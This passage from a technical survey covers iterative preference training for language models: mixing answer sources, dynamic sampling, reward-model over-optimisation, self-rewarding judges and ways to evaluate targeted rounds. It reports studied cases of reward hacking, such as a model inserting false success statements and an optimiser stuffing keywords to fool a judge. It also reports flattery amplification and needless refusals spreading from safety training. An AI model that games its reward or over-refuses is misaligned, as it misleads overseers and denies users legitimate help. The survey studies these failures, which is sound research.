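| The model itself | 15.2% | 27.3% | 15.3% | 25.1% |
| Half from each | 20.6% | 29.4% | 21.1% | 29.1% |

The equal mixture won in all four comparisons. Training Llama on its own answers gave a higher win rate than training it on other models' answers in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and programming (7.0), but a lower one in creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (3.3). AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts in total, so these per-category differences are uncertain.

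The mixture may have worked because other models supply good answers that the current model rarely gives. More variety alone did not have the same effect. When Li and Khashabi sampled Llama's answers with more randomness, the answers got worse and the win rate stayed below 27%.

*AIR* (2025) compared mixtures for the same Tulu model. Pairing one of the model's own answers with each of four answers from other models gave the best results, beating pairs from other models alone by 1.4 points and pairs from Tulu alone by 2.6.

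These results fit the earlier finding that outside answers for the hardest prompts did not help. In that case the outside answer was always the chosen one, whereas in a mixture the judge can choose an answer from either source. A team working on open-ended tasks can therefore keep some pairs from other models in every round, as long as it checks that the chosen answers do not come almost entirely from one source. There is a stronger case for using mostly the model's own answers in mathematics and programming.

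### Dynamic sampling as continuous targeting

Online training can focus on prompts the model only sometimes answers correctly, without first building a set of failures. In GRPO, for example, a prompt whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong provides no training signal, because every reward equals the group's average.

*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which samples more prompts than it needs, discards those whose responses all get the same result, and continues until the batch is full. Because the current model or a very recent version generates the responses, the selection keeps up with changes in which prompts the model sometimes fails. A prompt drops out when the model masters it and returns if the model starts to make mistakes on it again.

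With groups of eight, the three Codex problems from earlier would stay in the batch 57%, 77% and 4% of the time. If 57% of groups are uniform, as in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, you have to sample about 2.3 times as many prompts as the batch holds to fill it.

In DAPO's experiment, training reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling than without it. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that after accuracy peaked at around step 75, the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. The paper attributes this to the filter, which it says can remove the correct answers and leave the inferior ones. That does not match DAPO's procedure, which discards whole prompts and keeps at least one correct answer in every remaining group. Overtraining on a narrow set of prompts is another possible cause.

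*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling with a fixed group size for discarding most hard prompts and concentrating on those of medium difficulty. Its method draws more answers for hard prompts, much as *Knapsack RL* does. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but gives more weight to the rare correct answers on hard prompts.

### What separate rounds can still do

Dynamic sampling needs a judge fast enough to score answers during training. Human judges usually can't label thousands of answers between two updates, so their preferences have to be collected in rounds. A reward model is fast enough, but its scores rarely tie exactly, so a filter that drops prompts whose answers all score the same would remove almost nothing. A team would need to set a minimum score gap instead.

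Separate rounds also give a team time to add verified solutions to unsolved prompts, correct faulty answer keys and check the new model before training continues.

For some tasks, generating answers is the main expense. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents that research a question over many steps and avoids online training because of the cost. It samples several attempts at each task from the fine-tuned model and pairs the two best with the two worst. This produces about 21,000 pairs for a single run of DPO.

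The two approaches can work together. Dynamic sampling suits prompts with an automatic checker, and separate rounds can deal with the unsolved prompts and with tasks that need human judgement.

### Four rounds with a simulated human judge

When the judge is a reward model, refreshing the data means updating that model as well as generating new answers. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) warns that online DPO may give poorer results if a weak model supplies the labels and stays fixed as the policy changes. Wolf and colleagues studied what to keep between rounds when both the reward model and the policy are updated.

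The researchers replaced human judges with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models that guided it had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions, the large model labelled pairs of answers, and a new small reward model learned from the labels. The policy then trained against the small model for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Most settings had eight runs of four rounds each, and the researchers tested the policies on 2,000 other instructions.

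This design makes over-optimisation visible as a gap between the small model's scores and the large model's. The researchers varied what the next round inherited:

| Inherited from earlier rounds | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | Newest 1,000 only; 1,000 sampled from all rounds; all of them | Using all of them worked best |
| Reward for training the policy | Newest reward model; mean or minimum score of all the reward models; one model with their average weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
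| Starting weights for the policy | Supervised model; latest policy; a point between old and new weights | The supervised model was the most robust |

In the experiments comparing data and rewards, the policy restarted from the supervised model each round. In the first round, the true score fell below zero when the policy had moved more than about 200 nats (units of Kullback–Leibler divergence calculated with natural logarithms) from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance for every method of combining the data. Pooling all the preference comparisons had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats.

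Pooling also gave the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. The sample of 1,000 from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest 1,000, so the quantity of data probably mattered more than its age. A run with 4,000 new comparisons in the last round would test this, but it would require more labels. Keeping the old labels is the obvious choice for a team that already has them.

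Combining old reward models was a poor substitute for pooling the data when the models were small. With larger models of 160 million parameters, using the mean or minimum of their scores came close to pooling by the fourth round, but this requires running every reward model during policy training.

The choice of starting weights mattered most. Some policies over-optimised in the first round, and continuing to train them often made them worse. When each round started from the latest policy, the average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Policies that restarted from the supervised model improved every round, even though old comparisons were sampled in the same way. Wolf and colleagues think over-optimised policies failed to recover partly because their answers had become less varied. Starting from weights between the old and new ones improved the average steadily,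 but the runs that had over-optimised most still did not recover.

A restart keeps the information from earlier rounds, because the new reward model is trained on all the comparisons. However, the policy has to repeat its training, and it may not improve as much as a policy that continues successfully. Most of the methods gained little after the third round.

DPO has no separate reward model to retain what was learned in earlier rounds, so a restart would mean training the supervised model on the pairs from all rounds. Only the first round's pairs would then be on-policy at the start of training. Wolf and colleagues did not test such a restart, but continued DPO can amplify unwanted traits in the model's answers, which is another reason to try one.

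### Keeping old prompts

Old data can also protect abilities that the new round does not train. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, which raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 58.7%. They then trained it on conversation, and its accuracy fell to 33.3%, well below where it started. A fresh copy trained on both at once reached 57.3% and also improved greatly at conversation.

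The reverse order, conversation first and then mathematics, did much less harm. The model reached 54.7% on MATH-500 and improved further on AlpacaEval. The damage in the first case may therefore depend on the reward model used for conversation as well as on the change of task.

A targeted round has the same risk if its failure set contains mainly one kind of prompt. The team can include prompts from earlier rounds and sample new answers to them, which keeps the old tasks in training without reusing outdated mistakes. Prompts that the model now always gets right won't produce pairs, so the team has to test those tasks separately.

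### Resetting the reference model

The starting weights and the reference model are separate choices. A team can continue training from the latest policy while still penalising movement away from the original model. More often, teams also make the latest policy the new reference model. This resets the divergence penalty to zero at the start of the round, even though the policy has already moved away from the original model.

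The formula for the best policy under the penalty shows the effect. If the first round reaches its target exactly, it multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, apart from the factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. A second round with a new reference model multiplies them by the same amount again. After $T$ rounds, as Zhang and Zhang show,

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

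A single round with a penalty of $\beta/T$ would produce the same result, so three rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ have the same exact target as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

The Codex sum problem, with its pass rate of 0.17, shows how the drift adds up. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and that $\beta$ is 1 to keep the steps small:

| Round | Pass rate | Divergence from the round's reference model | Divergence from the original model |
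|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

Each round's change looks small when measured against that round's reference model, but the total divergence after three rounds is nearly ten times the first round's and about three times the sum of the three separate values. The drift is useful in this example because the judge rewards only correct answers. If the judge also rewarded length or flattery, the same process would multiply those preferences in every round.

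Real training does not reach the exact target each time, so the drift may be smaller. But resets can make a large difference. In experiments with GGPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Zhang and Zhang replaced the reference model every 160 updates in a run of 8,000. The model averaged 46.6% on five mathematics tests, compared with 33.0% when the reference model stayed fixed. GRPO reached 42.6% with a fixed reference model, so the need for resets depends on the method.

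Resets can also make training more stable. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the original reference model during online DPO on mathematics, the answers sometimes became extremely short and the validation reward fell. In *PrefPI* (2026), DPO in rounds was unstable for a diffusion model that generates trajectories. Training became much more stable after the researchers made several changes at once, including using the previous policy as both starting point and reference model, so the reset may not have been the main cause.

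A team that resets the reference model every round should therefore also measure divergence from the original model, using the same prompts each time. If divergence grows faster than true quality, the team can increase $\beta$ or return to an older reference model.

### From 410 million parameters to larger models

Wolf and colleagues' policy was about a twentieth the size of the 8-billion-parameter models in many of the experiments described so far. They chose a small policy partly because an earlier study had found that policy size did not affect the shape of the over-optimisation curve. That finding suggests that a larger model's true score would also rise and then fall, but it doesn't show that the fall would begin after the same amount of training or that the same starting weights would always be best.

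Larger reward models gave better results in these experiments and made starting from weights between the old and new ones more competitive with restarting from the supervised model. The advantage of restarting could shrink further with a much stronger reward model. But the simulated judge labelled more consistently than a group of people would, so real labels could make over-optimisation worse. The divergence penalty was also very weak, which made it easier for the policy to reach answers that the reward model scored wrongly.

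The advice to pool comparisons should carry over best, because more relevant labels leave fewer exploitable errors in a reward model of any size. The limit of three rounds is much less certain. Llama-2-70B-Chat also improved little after its third round in Pang and colleagues' experiments, but its solutions were checked against an answer key. So gains can level off even without an exploitable reward model, for example because the remaining prompts no longer produce useful pairs.

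Those experiments also show that continuing from the latest policy can work for a large model with a reliable judge. With a learned judge, it is safer to save the weights before each round and compare the continued policy with one restarted from the supervised model. If the continued policy has clearly over-optimised, the team should go back to the saved weights, because Wolf and colleagues' results suggest further training may not repair it.

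## What goes wrong when a model learns from its own errors

Each round trains on data that the previous model helped to produce, so a small flaw in the judge, the answers or the prompts can return in the next round and grow. One result is over-optimisation, which Wolf and colleagues measured over four rounds. Other failures have different causes, and an average test score can hide several of these failures.

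### When correct answers fill the failure set

A failure set can include correct answers that the judge failed by mistake. Suppose a judge catches every real error but also fails 5% of correct answers. If the model's true error rate is $e$, false alarms make up this share of the failure set:

$$\frac{0.05\,(1-e)}{e + 0.05\,(1-e)}$$

For 10,000 prompts with one answer each, this gives:

| True error rate | Real errors | Correct answers failed | False alarms as a share of the failure set |
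|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 17% |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 83% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. As the model improves and real errors become rare, false alarms come to make up most of the failures the judge flags. The team therefore sees the measured failure rate stop falling a little above 5%, however many rounds it runs.

Sampling more answers does not solve the problem. If the model always answers a prompt correctly, a judge that wrongly fails 5% of correct answers still has a $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%, chance of failing at least one of eight. About a third of the prompts the model has mastered would therefore seem to be on the failure boundary, and each would produce a pair in which both answers are right.

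The harm from a checker's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. Random false alarms push the model in no consistent direction, so they mostly waste computing power. But if a checker marks every correct answer written as a fraction as wrong, the pairs teach the model to avoid fractions. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye in which a checker with up to 15% wrong labels gave most of the improvement of a perfect one. That work used a fixed set of tasks, however, and targeting is riskier because it concentrates the checker's mistakes in the training data.

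A 5% error rate may also be optimistic. In one project described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge on 15 software directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them only 51.9% of the time. The project also used an optimiser that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the judge's score. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser added a stock opening full of them to every explanation, which raised the scores without improving the explanations.

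Training a model's weights can have the same effect. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for a model that predicts how software environments respond to an agent. The model learned to insert statements that an operation had succeeded, which raised the judge's score without making the predictions more accurate. To fix this, the developers based part of the reward on a rule-based checker, which such statements cannot influence.

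The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to check only the failed answers a second time. In the last row of the table, a second judge with the same error rate but independent mistakes would leave about 25 false alarms alongside the 100 real errors, reducing the false alarms' share of the failures from 83% to 20%. Running the same judge twice would help much less, because a wrong answer key gives the same result each time. It also helps to have someone read 50 randomly chosen failures in each round, which is enough to tell whether false alarms are a small minority or most of the set.

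### A model as its own judge

A separate judge costs money and may become outdated as the policy changes. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the policy as its own judge. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on 3,200 good answers and 1,630 examples of grading answers from 0 to 5. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair for DPO.

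| | AlpacaEval 2.0, ordinary win rate | Average answer length | Pairs ranked as people ranked them | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| First DPO round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| Second DPO round | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge even though the DPO rounds contained no new grading examples. It still disagreed with people on 18% of pairs, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell. The win rate isn't corrected for length, so longer answers may explain part of the gain. However, in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the model to a supervised baseline more often after later rounds.

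*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to train the judging skill directly. The same model also acts as a meta-judge, which compares two of its own written judgments of an answer and picks the more accurate one. The preferred and rejected judgments form extra DPO pairs. The researchers ran four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 5,000 prompts each, and trained the judging skill only in the first two. They compared this with a version of self-rewarding that used the same control on answer length:

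| | Self-rewarding, AlpacaEval | Meta-rewarding, AlpacaEval | Self-rewarding, Arena-Hard | Meta-rewarding, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

Meta-rewarding finished 4 points ahead on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but it had led by less than a point one round earlier. On Arena-Hard, the final difference was within the margin of error.

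The judge's scores showed clear signs of saturation. After two rounds of judge training, its average score on the same set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from excellent ones. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round. The meta-judge also became more likely to choose whichever judgment came first. A team can monitor these changes by having each new judge score the same saved answers.

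Even after four rounds, the judge agreed with GPT-4 on only 57% of 170 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to 64% when the model compared its best and worst answers out of seven, which is closer to how it built its training pairs. Self-rewarding can evidently work with a weak judge if the two answers in each pair differ enough in quality.

The gap between chosen and rejected answers tends to shrink over rounds of self-rewarding. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from several rounds and found that the gap became nine times smaller. As the answers become more alike, so do their gradients, and the DPO update shrinks towards zero.

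Their remedy uses answers from older and newer versions of the model. The rejected answer is the initial model's worst if that scores lower than the current model's worst. To get the chosen answer, the team trains a temporary next model and uses its best answer if that scores higher than the current model's best. With Llama-3.1-8B, two rounds of this method reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.9% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which used a similar amount of compute. Changing only the rejected answers reached 25.7%, so that change accounts for most of the gain.

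The result for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, calls for caution because the new method raised the ordinary win rate from 3.4% to 8.2% but left the length-controlled rate at 3.4%. Wang and colleagues also found that replacing self-judging with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge improved both methods.

Other attempts to improve the signal change how the model judges. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the poor results in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to make the reward signals inside a model agree.

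But agreement within a model is not evidence that it is right. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a simplified version in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. If the current model is also the reference model, the formula for the best policy given earlier becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

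Each round makes likely answers more likely, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. If each round reaches its exact target, the first answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. This helps if the first answer is right, but if the second is right, three rounds reduce its share from 40% to about 4%. A team that uses self-judging therefore needs some prompts with known answers to check whether the rounds are reinforcing correct answers or errors.

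### Length and other habits of style

Answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiment became 2.3 times as long over two DPO rounds. This can happen even if the judge has only a weak preference for length. Suppose a model writes seven answers to each prompt, their lengths have a standard deviation of 400 characters, and the correlation between length and the judge's score is 0.2. The highest of seven scores is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer is about $0.2 \times 1.35 \times 400 = 108$ characters longer than average. The rejected answer, which has the lowest score, is shorter than average by the same amount. The chosen answer is therefore about 216 characters longer than the rejected one on average, and the next round starts from a model that already writes longer answers.

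*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* controls answer length when choosing preference pairs. It treats answers with scores close to the best as equally good and chooses the shortest. Among answers with scores close to the worst, it rejects the longest. The parameter $\rho$ sets how close the scores must be. If the best score is 5, the worst is 3 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the chosen answer must score at least 4.2 and the rejected one at most 3.8.

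The researchers tested several settings in the fourth round of self-rewarding:

| Length control | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |
| Filter for answers over 2,500 characters | 32.9% | 33.3% | 1,982 |

Shorter answers lowered the ordinary win rate by 4 points but did not lower the corrected one. A team that watched only the ordinary rate would have turned length control off. The method of control also matters, because the simple filter did worse on both measures than no control.

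A stronger reward model does not necessarily help. When the researchers used a separate 34-billion-parameter model to choose the pairs, the length-controlled win rate after the first round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for meta-rewarding. They suspect that the larger model favoured long answers.

Length is the best-measured habit because it is easy to count and the standard tests correct for it. The same calculation applies to bullet points, compliments to the user and confident wording, which the length correction doesn't remove. Before training, a team can count these features in the chosen and rejected answers. If 60% of the chosen answers but only 30% of the rejected ones open with a compliment, the model will probably learn to give more compliments. The team can then select pairs whose answers are more alike in that respect.

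### Corrections that spread too far

Suppose a round targets dangerous answers, and in every pair the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one gives the dangerous help. These pairs fit the rule "refuse dangerous requests", but they may fit "refuse any request that mentions poison" equally well. A model that learns the broader rule will refuse to tell a cat owner which houseplants are poisonous. More rounds of the same kind will not correct this, because a judge that checks only for dangerous answers never marks a needless refusal as a failure.

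Because most requests are harmless, a small increase in needless refusals can outweigh a large improvement on the target. As an illustration, take 10,000 requests, of which 1% are dangerous:

| | Before the round | After the round | Change in number of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous requests | 90% refused | 99% refused | 9 more |
| 9,900 harmless requests | 1% refused | 3% refused | 198 more |

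A test of only dangerous requests would show a 9-point gain but not the 22 new needless refusals for each additional correct refusal.

The evidence that narrow training can affect a model's broader behavior is stronger than the evidence that targeted rounds cause over-refusal. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data made models misbehave more broadly. These findings make over-refusal plausible, but they do not show how often a targeted round would cause it. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues described earlier, training on pairs that often contained two refusals instead made the model refuse less.

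Roe and colleagues also warn about excessive hedging, because human graders may reward cautious answers. This is a milder form of the same problem, but a model can add warnings to every answer without refusing any request, so a count of refusals would not reveal it.

The obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts that closely resemble the dangerous ones, with the helpful answer marked as chosen and the refusal as rejected. If half of the prompts about poison are dangerous and half are harmless, the word "poison" no longer predicts which answer the judge will choose. The team should keep some of these harmless prompts out of training and report the refusal rate on them next to the safety score.

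### Tendencies that build up over rounds

A model that learns from its own answers might strengthen a tendency it already has, even without a new correction. Roe and colleagues tested this by giving models one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or misalignment, which they introduced through risky financial advice. They then repeatedly trained a new model on the output of the previous one.

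After each cycle, the model answered 12 everyday questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the trait appeared on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first seeded model's score.

| Training | Starting weights in each cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | Initial model | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
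| Training on free-form documents | Initial model | Traits amplified in 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO | Latest model | Strong amplification for bliss and optimism, moderate for misanthropy, very little for misalignment |
| DPO | Initial model | Mostly no amplification |

"Idempotent" in the paper's title describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated. Supervised training mostly fits that description, since amplification was rare and fragile. With 24 seed examples, the optimistic trait grew under two settings, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. The researchers repeated runs in which a trait had grown. With the same seeded model but new random numbers, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they retrained the seeded model as well, it grew in 1 of 170.

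Amplification under DPO was much more reliable and occurred across a wide range of settings. In each cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, which did not have the trait. Every cycle therefore pushed the policy further in the same direction, and because the weights carried over, the changes added up. Restarting from the initial model removed most of this effect. The paper reports an exception to the abstract's claim that amplification "vanishes" with restarts. With a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, the trait still grew, but only through the second cycle.

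Carrying over the weights does not seem to cause amplification by itself. The researchers found no significant amplification when they trained one model continuously on its own documents. The more likely cause is carried-over weights combined with a repeated preference in one direction.

Amplified traits often made answers less coherent, which would help a team notice them. Some models trained with supervised fine-tuning ended up writing almost nothing but emojis. With DPO, amplified traits were harder to notice because coherence scores usually stayed fairly high while a trait grew, although in some runs the average sentence became very short by the fourth cycle.

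These pairs always favoured the newer model, whichever answer was better. A targeted round can avoid this by taking both answers from the current model and having a checker pick the correct one. A trait then grows only if it appears more often in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Temporal Self-Rewarding is closer to the experiment, because many of its rejected answers come from the initial model and its chosen answers from later ones. Nobody measured traits such as flattery there, but average answer length rose from 1,324 to 2,063 in two rounds.

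The DPO experiments were also small, covering four traits on a 4-billion-parameter model, mostly with 40 to 160 pairs per cycle. Still, Roe and colleagues cite earlier work by Ren and colleagues, which found that repeated training can amplify a model's existing biases and included an on-policy DPO experiment on length. The risk therefore extends beyond pairs that always favour the newer model.

Restarting from an early model is the most direct remedy, and it worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation. If a restart would lose too much progress, the team can limit how many rounds build on one another. Either way, the team should measure traits that graders tend to like, such as flattery and exaggerated optimism, on the same prompts after every round.

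### Tasks the model writes for itself

A method that generates new prompts can also fail because the prompts get worse. Pu and colleagues studied this in reinforcement learning, not in training on preference pairs. They used Qwen3-4B-Base as both the proposer, which wrote short Python programs, each with an input, and the solver, which predicted what each program would print.

The researchers varied two safeguards. The first was a filter that admitted a program only if it ran successfully and printed the same result on two runs. The second was the solver's reward. The grounded version compared the solver's prediction of a program's output with the real output, while the self-consistency version was the share of the solver's 16 predictions that agreed with the one being scored. The proposer's reward was higher when the solver failed. It also had two versions, one grounded and one based on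 the output the proposer had stated for its own program.

They ran the same seven combinations on a second task, which used a very simple programming language with 15 operations. Every valid program in that language outputs exactly one whole number.

| Filter | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Before training | Before training | 14% | 53% |
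| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claimed output | Self-consistency | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claimed output | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claimed output | Self-consistency | 0.7% | 18% |

The model learned under every reward when the filter was on. Without the filter, accuracy on Python fell almost to zero, even when the solver's reward was grounded in the real output. The proposer had begun to write programs whose output could change between runs, so there was no stable answer to learn. Such programs cannot exist in the simple language, and there a solver with a grounded reward stayed near its starting accuracy even without the filter.

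Self-consistency failed on both tasks without the filter, because the solver could earn the full reward by giving the same wrong prediction every time. On Python, a grounded proposer sped up this failure. Pu and colleagues think its cleaner programs made it easier for the solver's predictions to agree.

They conclude that filtering the tasks matters more than improving the reward. The Python results support this, but the filter depends on running the programs. Running them gives the system outside information about which tasks have a definite answer, even if the solver's reward never uses that answer.

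Small failures in the filter were hard to detect. When it let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python test barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of bad programs, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%. Even at 40%, the average score on a broader mix of tests was 33%, slightly above the 31% at the start of training. The reward gap was the earliest sign of the problem, but measuring it requires true answers for at least some of the training tasks.

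When the researchers used a strict filter for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak, accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% when the filter stayed strict throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because the same leak did almost no damage when it was present from the start. Differences between individual training runs may partly explain this, so the exact thresholds are less certain than the overall pattern.

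A strict filter also has a drawback. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool, and progress stopped. Loosening the filter did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

Preference training may respond differently, but a prompt without a definite answer would still cause problems, because the judge would have no sound basis for choosing between the answers. For generated mathematics or programming problems, a team can have two different models solve each problem and keep it only if their results match. The team should still check some of the kept problems by hand, because two models can make the same mistake.

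## Checking whether a round worked

Counting how many prompts from the old failure set the new model gets right usually overstates the improvement, because the old model failed some of them by chance and would pass on a second try without any training. A fair check also needs a rerun of the old model, prompts not used in training, and a second training run that does not target failures.

### Failures that repair themselves

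Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts and draws one answer to each. Half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. These numbers are invented, and the rest of the example is calculated from them.

| Pass rate | Prompts | Expected failures | Failures that pass when the same model tries again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 500 | 350 | 105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 150 |

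With no training, 37.5% of the failures look repaired. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: a group selected for bad results tends to do better next time, because part of what got it selected was chance. For any mix of pass rates $p$, the share that passes on the second try is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-p]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the prompts.

The control is to sample the old model again on the same 400 prompts. If the trained model passes 220 of them and the old model passes 150, the round repaired about 70 prompts. A team that has already drawn eight answers per prompt can use four to select the failures and the other four as the baseline, without sampling again. Stricter selection does not remove the problem. If the team keeps only prompts that fail all eight times, about 29 of the harder prompts remain, and the untrained model will still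 pass 30% of those on its next attempt.

The old model would also fail 150 of the 600 prompts it passed the first time if it were tested again, so it would seem to have lost the ability to handle a quarter of them.

Two studies of language-model agents show how much self-repair rates vary. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) returned failed runs to an earlier step and let the agent continue. The agent fixed 16% of them with no help and 45% when told which check it had failed, so only the 29-point difference is evidence that the hint helped. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, studied 536 failed runs. Restarting the whole task up to three times repaired at most 6.9% of them, even with feedback on the failed answer, while a single correction at the step where the run went wrong repaired 20.2%. A team therefore has to measure the rate on its own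 failure set.

A team learns nothing from resampling if the test uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so tends to give the same answer every time. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), Qwen3-4B wrote short Lua programs and predicted their output. Each round trained the model on the true output of programs it had got wrong at least once in four tries. This was supervised training without preference pairs, but the testing problem is the same. The exam contained 889 programs that the starting model had failed in all four sampled attempts. Under greedy decoding, the starting model got the same 12 right in each of two runs. After one round, four separately trained models got between 92 and 131 right.

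Schröder then drew a new exam of 2,340 programs without selecting them by the starting model's answers. Average accuracy on this exam was 8.3% before training and 8.7% after the first round, so the first round's gain almost disappeared. The next two rounds raised accuracy to 13.8% and 16.7%. The new exam also covered more kinds of program, so selection may not explain the whole difference. But any change to the weights can flip answers that the model only narrowly gets wrong, and on the first exam nearly every flip had to be an improvement.

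### Five tests in order

The team should set aside the prompts for these tests before it builds any pairs, and run both the old and the new model on all of them.

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The old failure set, resampled | The repairs were luck | The model memorised the answers |
| 2. New prompts of the same failure types | Memorised answers | The fix works only on those types |
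| 3. Failure types withheld from training | A fix limited to the trained types | Untargeted training would have done as well |
| 4. A fixed set of earlier successes | Large losses on prompts the model used to get right | Damage to other abilities |
| 5. Unrelated tasks | Broad damage to the abilities tested | Damage that no test covers |

If the new model does no better than the old one on the first test, the round failed even on its own training prompts, and the team should look for a fault in the pairs or the training settings. If the model passes the first test but fails the second, it probably memorised answers. Rao and colleagues report that APT greatly reduced the number of low-scoring answers on its training prompts. They counted errors over all those prompts, which avoids regression to the mean, but they had used the same prompts and judge to build the pairs, so the scores on separate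 test sets are better evidence.

New prompts can also differ in form. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training against ten failures, including deception and flattery. They then checked the fixes on a held-out benchmark and in multi-turn conversations, where a model that had only learned the format of the training prompts would probably do badly.

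For the third test, the team sorts its failures into types, such as wrong dates or ignored length limits, and withholds a few random types from training. It must also keep prompts similar to the withheld ones out of the data it retrieves or generates. Suppose the trained types improve by 12 points and the withheld types by 4. Then about 8 points came from training on those particular types, and the other 4 from a more general improvement. Types differ in difficulty, so one withheld type is not enough. A round can succeed without improving the withheld types if the team only wanted to fix, for example, wrong dates.

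The set of earlier successes should stay the same from round to round. If the team rebuilds it from whatever the latest model gets right, abilities lost in previous rounds drop out of the test. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that models answered up to 25% of the questions in a benchmark correctly at some point during training but incorrectly at the end. Some of those early right answers may have been lucky, which is a reason to run the old model again. The set also has to be large, because even if the new model gets all of 100 earlier successes right, the true rate of loss could still be 3%.

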